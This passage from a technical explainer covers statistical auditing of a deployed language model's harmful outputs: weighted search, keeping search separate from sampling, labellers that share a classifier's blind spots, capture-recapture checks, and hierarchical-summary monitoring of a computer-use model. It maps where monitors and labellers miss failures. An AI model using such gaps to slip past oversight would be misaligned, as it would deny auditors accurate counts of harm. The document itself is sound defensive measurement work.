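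To find harmful answers in fewer attempts, the researchers altered the model's internal activations to make harmful text more likely, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from random sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Because the probabilities in this search are known, its results can be used to estimate the risk from a given prompt, but not to count failures among past outputs.

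Angell and colleagues also mix the original model into the altered one, so that every answer remains possible. They mix at each token, which limits the weights much less than a defensive mixture of whole outputs. If the two models have equal shares, each token can double the weight, so after 20 tokens it could in principle reach about a million. Switching back to the original model after the first few tokens can limit this growth.

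### Keeping the search separate from the estimate

Most searches do not have known selection probabilities. Nobody can say how likely a worker was to think of a particular web page, so a page found that way has no valid weight. If each such page were given the weight of an ordinary low-score output, 12 of them would wrongly add about 20,000 failures to the estimate. Applying the search's success rate to the whole low-score region would be even worse, because if 27% of searched outputs were failures, the region would appear to contain 267,000 failures.

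Failures found by a search can still count once each if they are real outputs from the audited period. If searchers find 40, the auditor can remove those 40 from the population, estimate the failures among the other 999,960 outputs, and add 40. This works only if the searchers did not use the sample to decide where to look. Otherwise they would tend to find failures that were already in the sample, and removing those would also remove their large weights, making the estimate too low. Test outputs generated by staff do not count, because they never reached a user.

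It helps to give the search its own budget, say 200 labels a week on top of the 2,000 for the sample. Searchers can then follow hunches and drop a topic when they lose interest. The auditor fixes the scores, slices and shares before drawing each week's sample and stores them with it. If searchers find a suspicious group this week, it can become a slice in next week's mixture, where random draws will show how common the failures are. Reviewers should label outputs from the search and the sample in one queue without knowing which is which, because they may judge an output more harshly if they know a searcher picked it.

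Outputs found by an automated search can count as part of the sample if the search picks them at random and records the draw probabilities at each step. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator remains unbiased as long as each draw uses probabilities fixed before that draw and no output's probability falls below its set minimum.

### When the labeller has the same blind spot

So far, we have assumed that reviewers recognise every failure in the sample. Suppose instead that the 200 hidden failures all help with illegal gambling, which the written policy bans but the reviewers' rubric (their labelling instructions) doesn't cover. Reviewers would record all 200 as harmless. Even if they labelled all million outputs, the audit would still report 800 failures, so a larger floor or a better slice would not help.

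A language model used as the labeller can miss the same harms as the classifier even with a complete rubric, especially if both learned from the same data. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues keep the labelling model separate from the models that enforce the policies. This makes the measurement less dependent on enforcement, but models built separately can still make the same errors.

Having several models vote does not solve this either. Kohli tested standard ways of combining votes that give better judges more weight, and even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. They recommend checking judges against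 a small set of trusted examples, but this can reveal a missing kind of harm only if the set includes it.

An auditor can also have a second group label part of the sample independently. Suppose the first group finds 112 failures in that part, the second finds 105, and 98 of these are found by both. If the groups miss failures independently, the first group recognises about $98/105 = 93\%$ of them, and that part of the sample contains about $112 \times 105/98 = 120$. If both groups use the rubric with no gambling category, neither finds the gambling failures, and the estimate of 120 leaves them out. The second group should therefore have a different background, such as experience in fraud or addiction services, and work from the full policy.

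Open-ended review asks reviewers whether the output breaks the policy and, separately, whether they see any other harm in it. Only the first answer counts towards the number of failures, but the second shows where the policy or the rubric may need a new category.

Anthropic has used this approach with a language model as the first reviewer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how the company monitored a version of Claude that can operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises a user's interactions together, which can expose harms such as click fraud that no single interaction reveals. The model is given a list of known harms and instructed to flag those and anything else that is overtly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

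People then read the interactions that the summary cites, along with a random sample of the others. When staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. This does not show that the model notices every unfamiliar harm, so auditors should also have people read some outputs without a summary. The slices are a good source for these outputs, since 300 draws from the slice in the example would contain about three hidden failures, while 600 uniform draws would usually contain none.

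### Updating the audit after a discovery

If an open-ended review finds that the model has been helping people gamble illegally, the developer should first add this harm to the rubric, with examples of harmful and harmless answers, and to the policy if it is missing there. The auditor should record which version of the rubric each estimate uses, because the reported number of failures will jump when the rubric changes, even if the model's behaviour does not change.

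The next step is to relabel stored samples under the new rubric. Dobi and colleagues periodically do this at Pinterest to keep results comparable as policies change. Past uniform draws are especially useful at this step. A year of weekly audits with a uniform share of 0.3 leaves about 31,000 labelled outputs from the low-score region. If the 200 failures were present every week, about six would be among them. Each has a weight of about 32 in the pooled estimate, so the auditor would estimate about 200 hidden failures per week, with a standard error of about 80, without drawing any new outputs. A year of audits without a floor would leave only about 130 low-score outputs, probably none of them failures.

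Relabelling 31,000 outputs by hand is expensive. A model given the new rubric can select likely cases for people to check, but people should also check a random sample of the rest in case the model misses some.

The developer can then retrain the classifier on the new examples and rescore all current outputs. Future samples should use the new scores, but stored samples must keep the probabilities with which the auditor drew them. If a low-score failure had a weight of 1,662 and the new classifier scores it 0.08, recalculating the weight from the new score would reduce it to about 7 and again hide most of the failures the old classifier missed.

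Once the new classifier reliably gives gambling outputs high scores, the auditor can move the 300 slice draws to another suspicious group. The uniform share should stay the same, because retraining on one kind of failure gives little information about how the classifier scores other kinds, and may even lower some of their scores.
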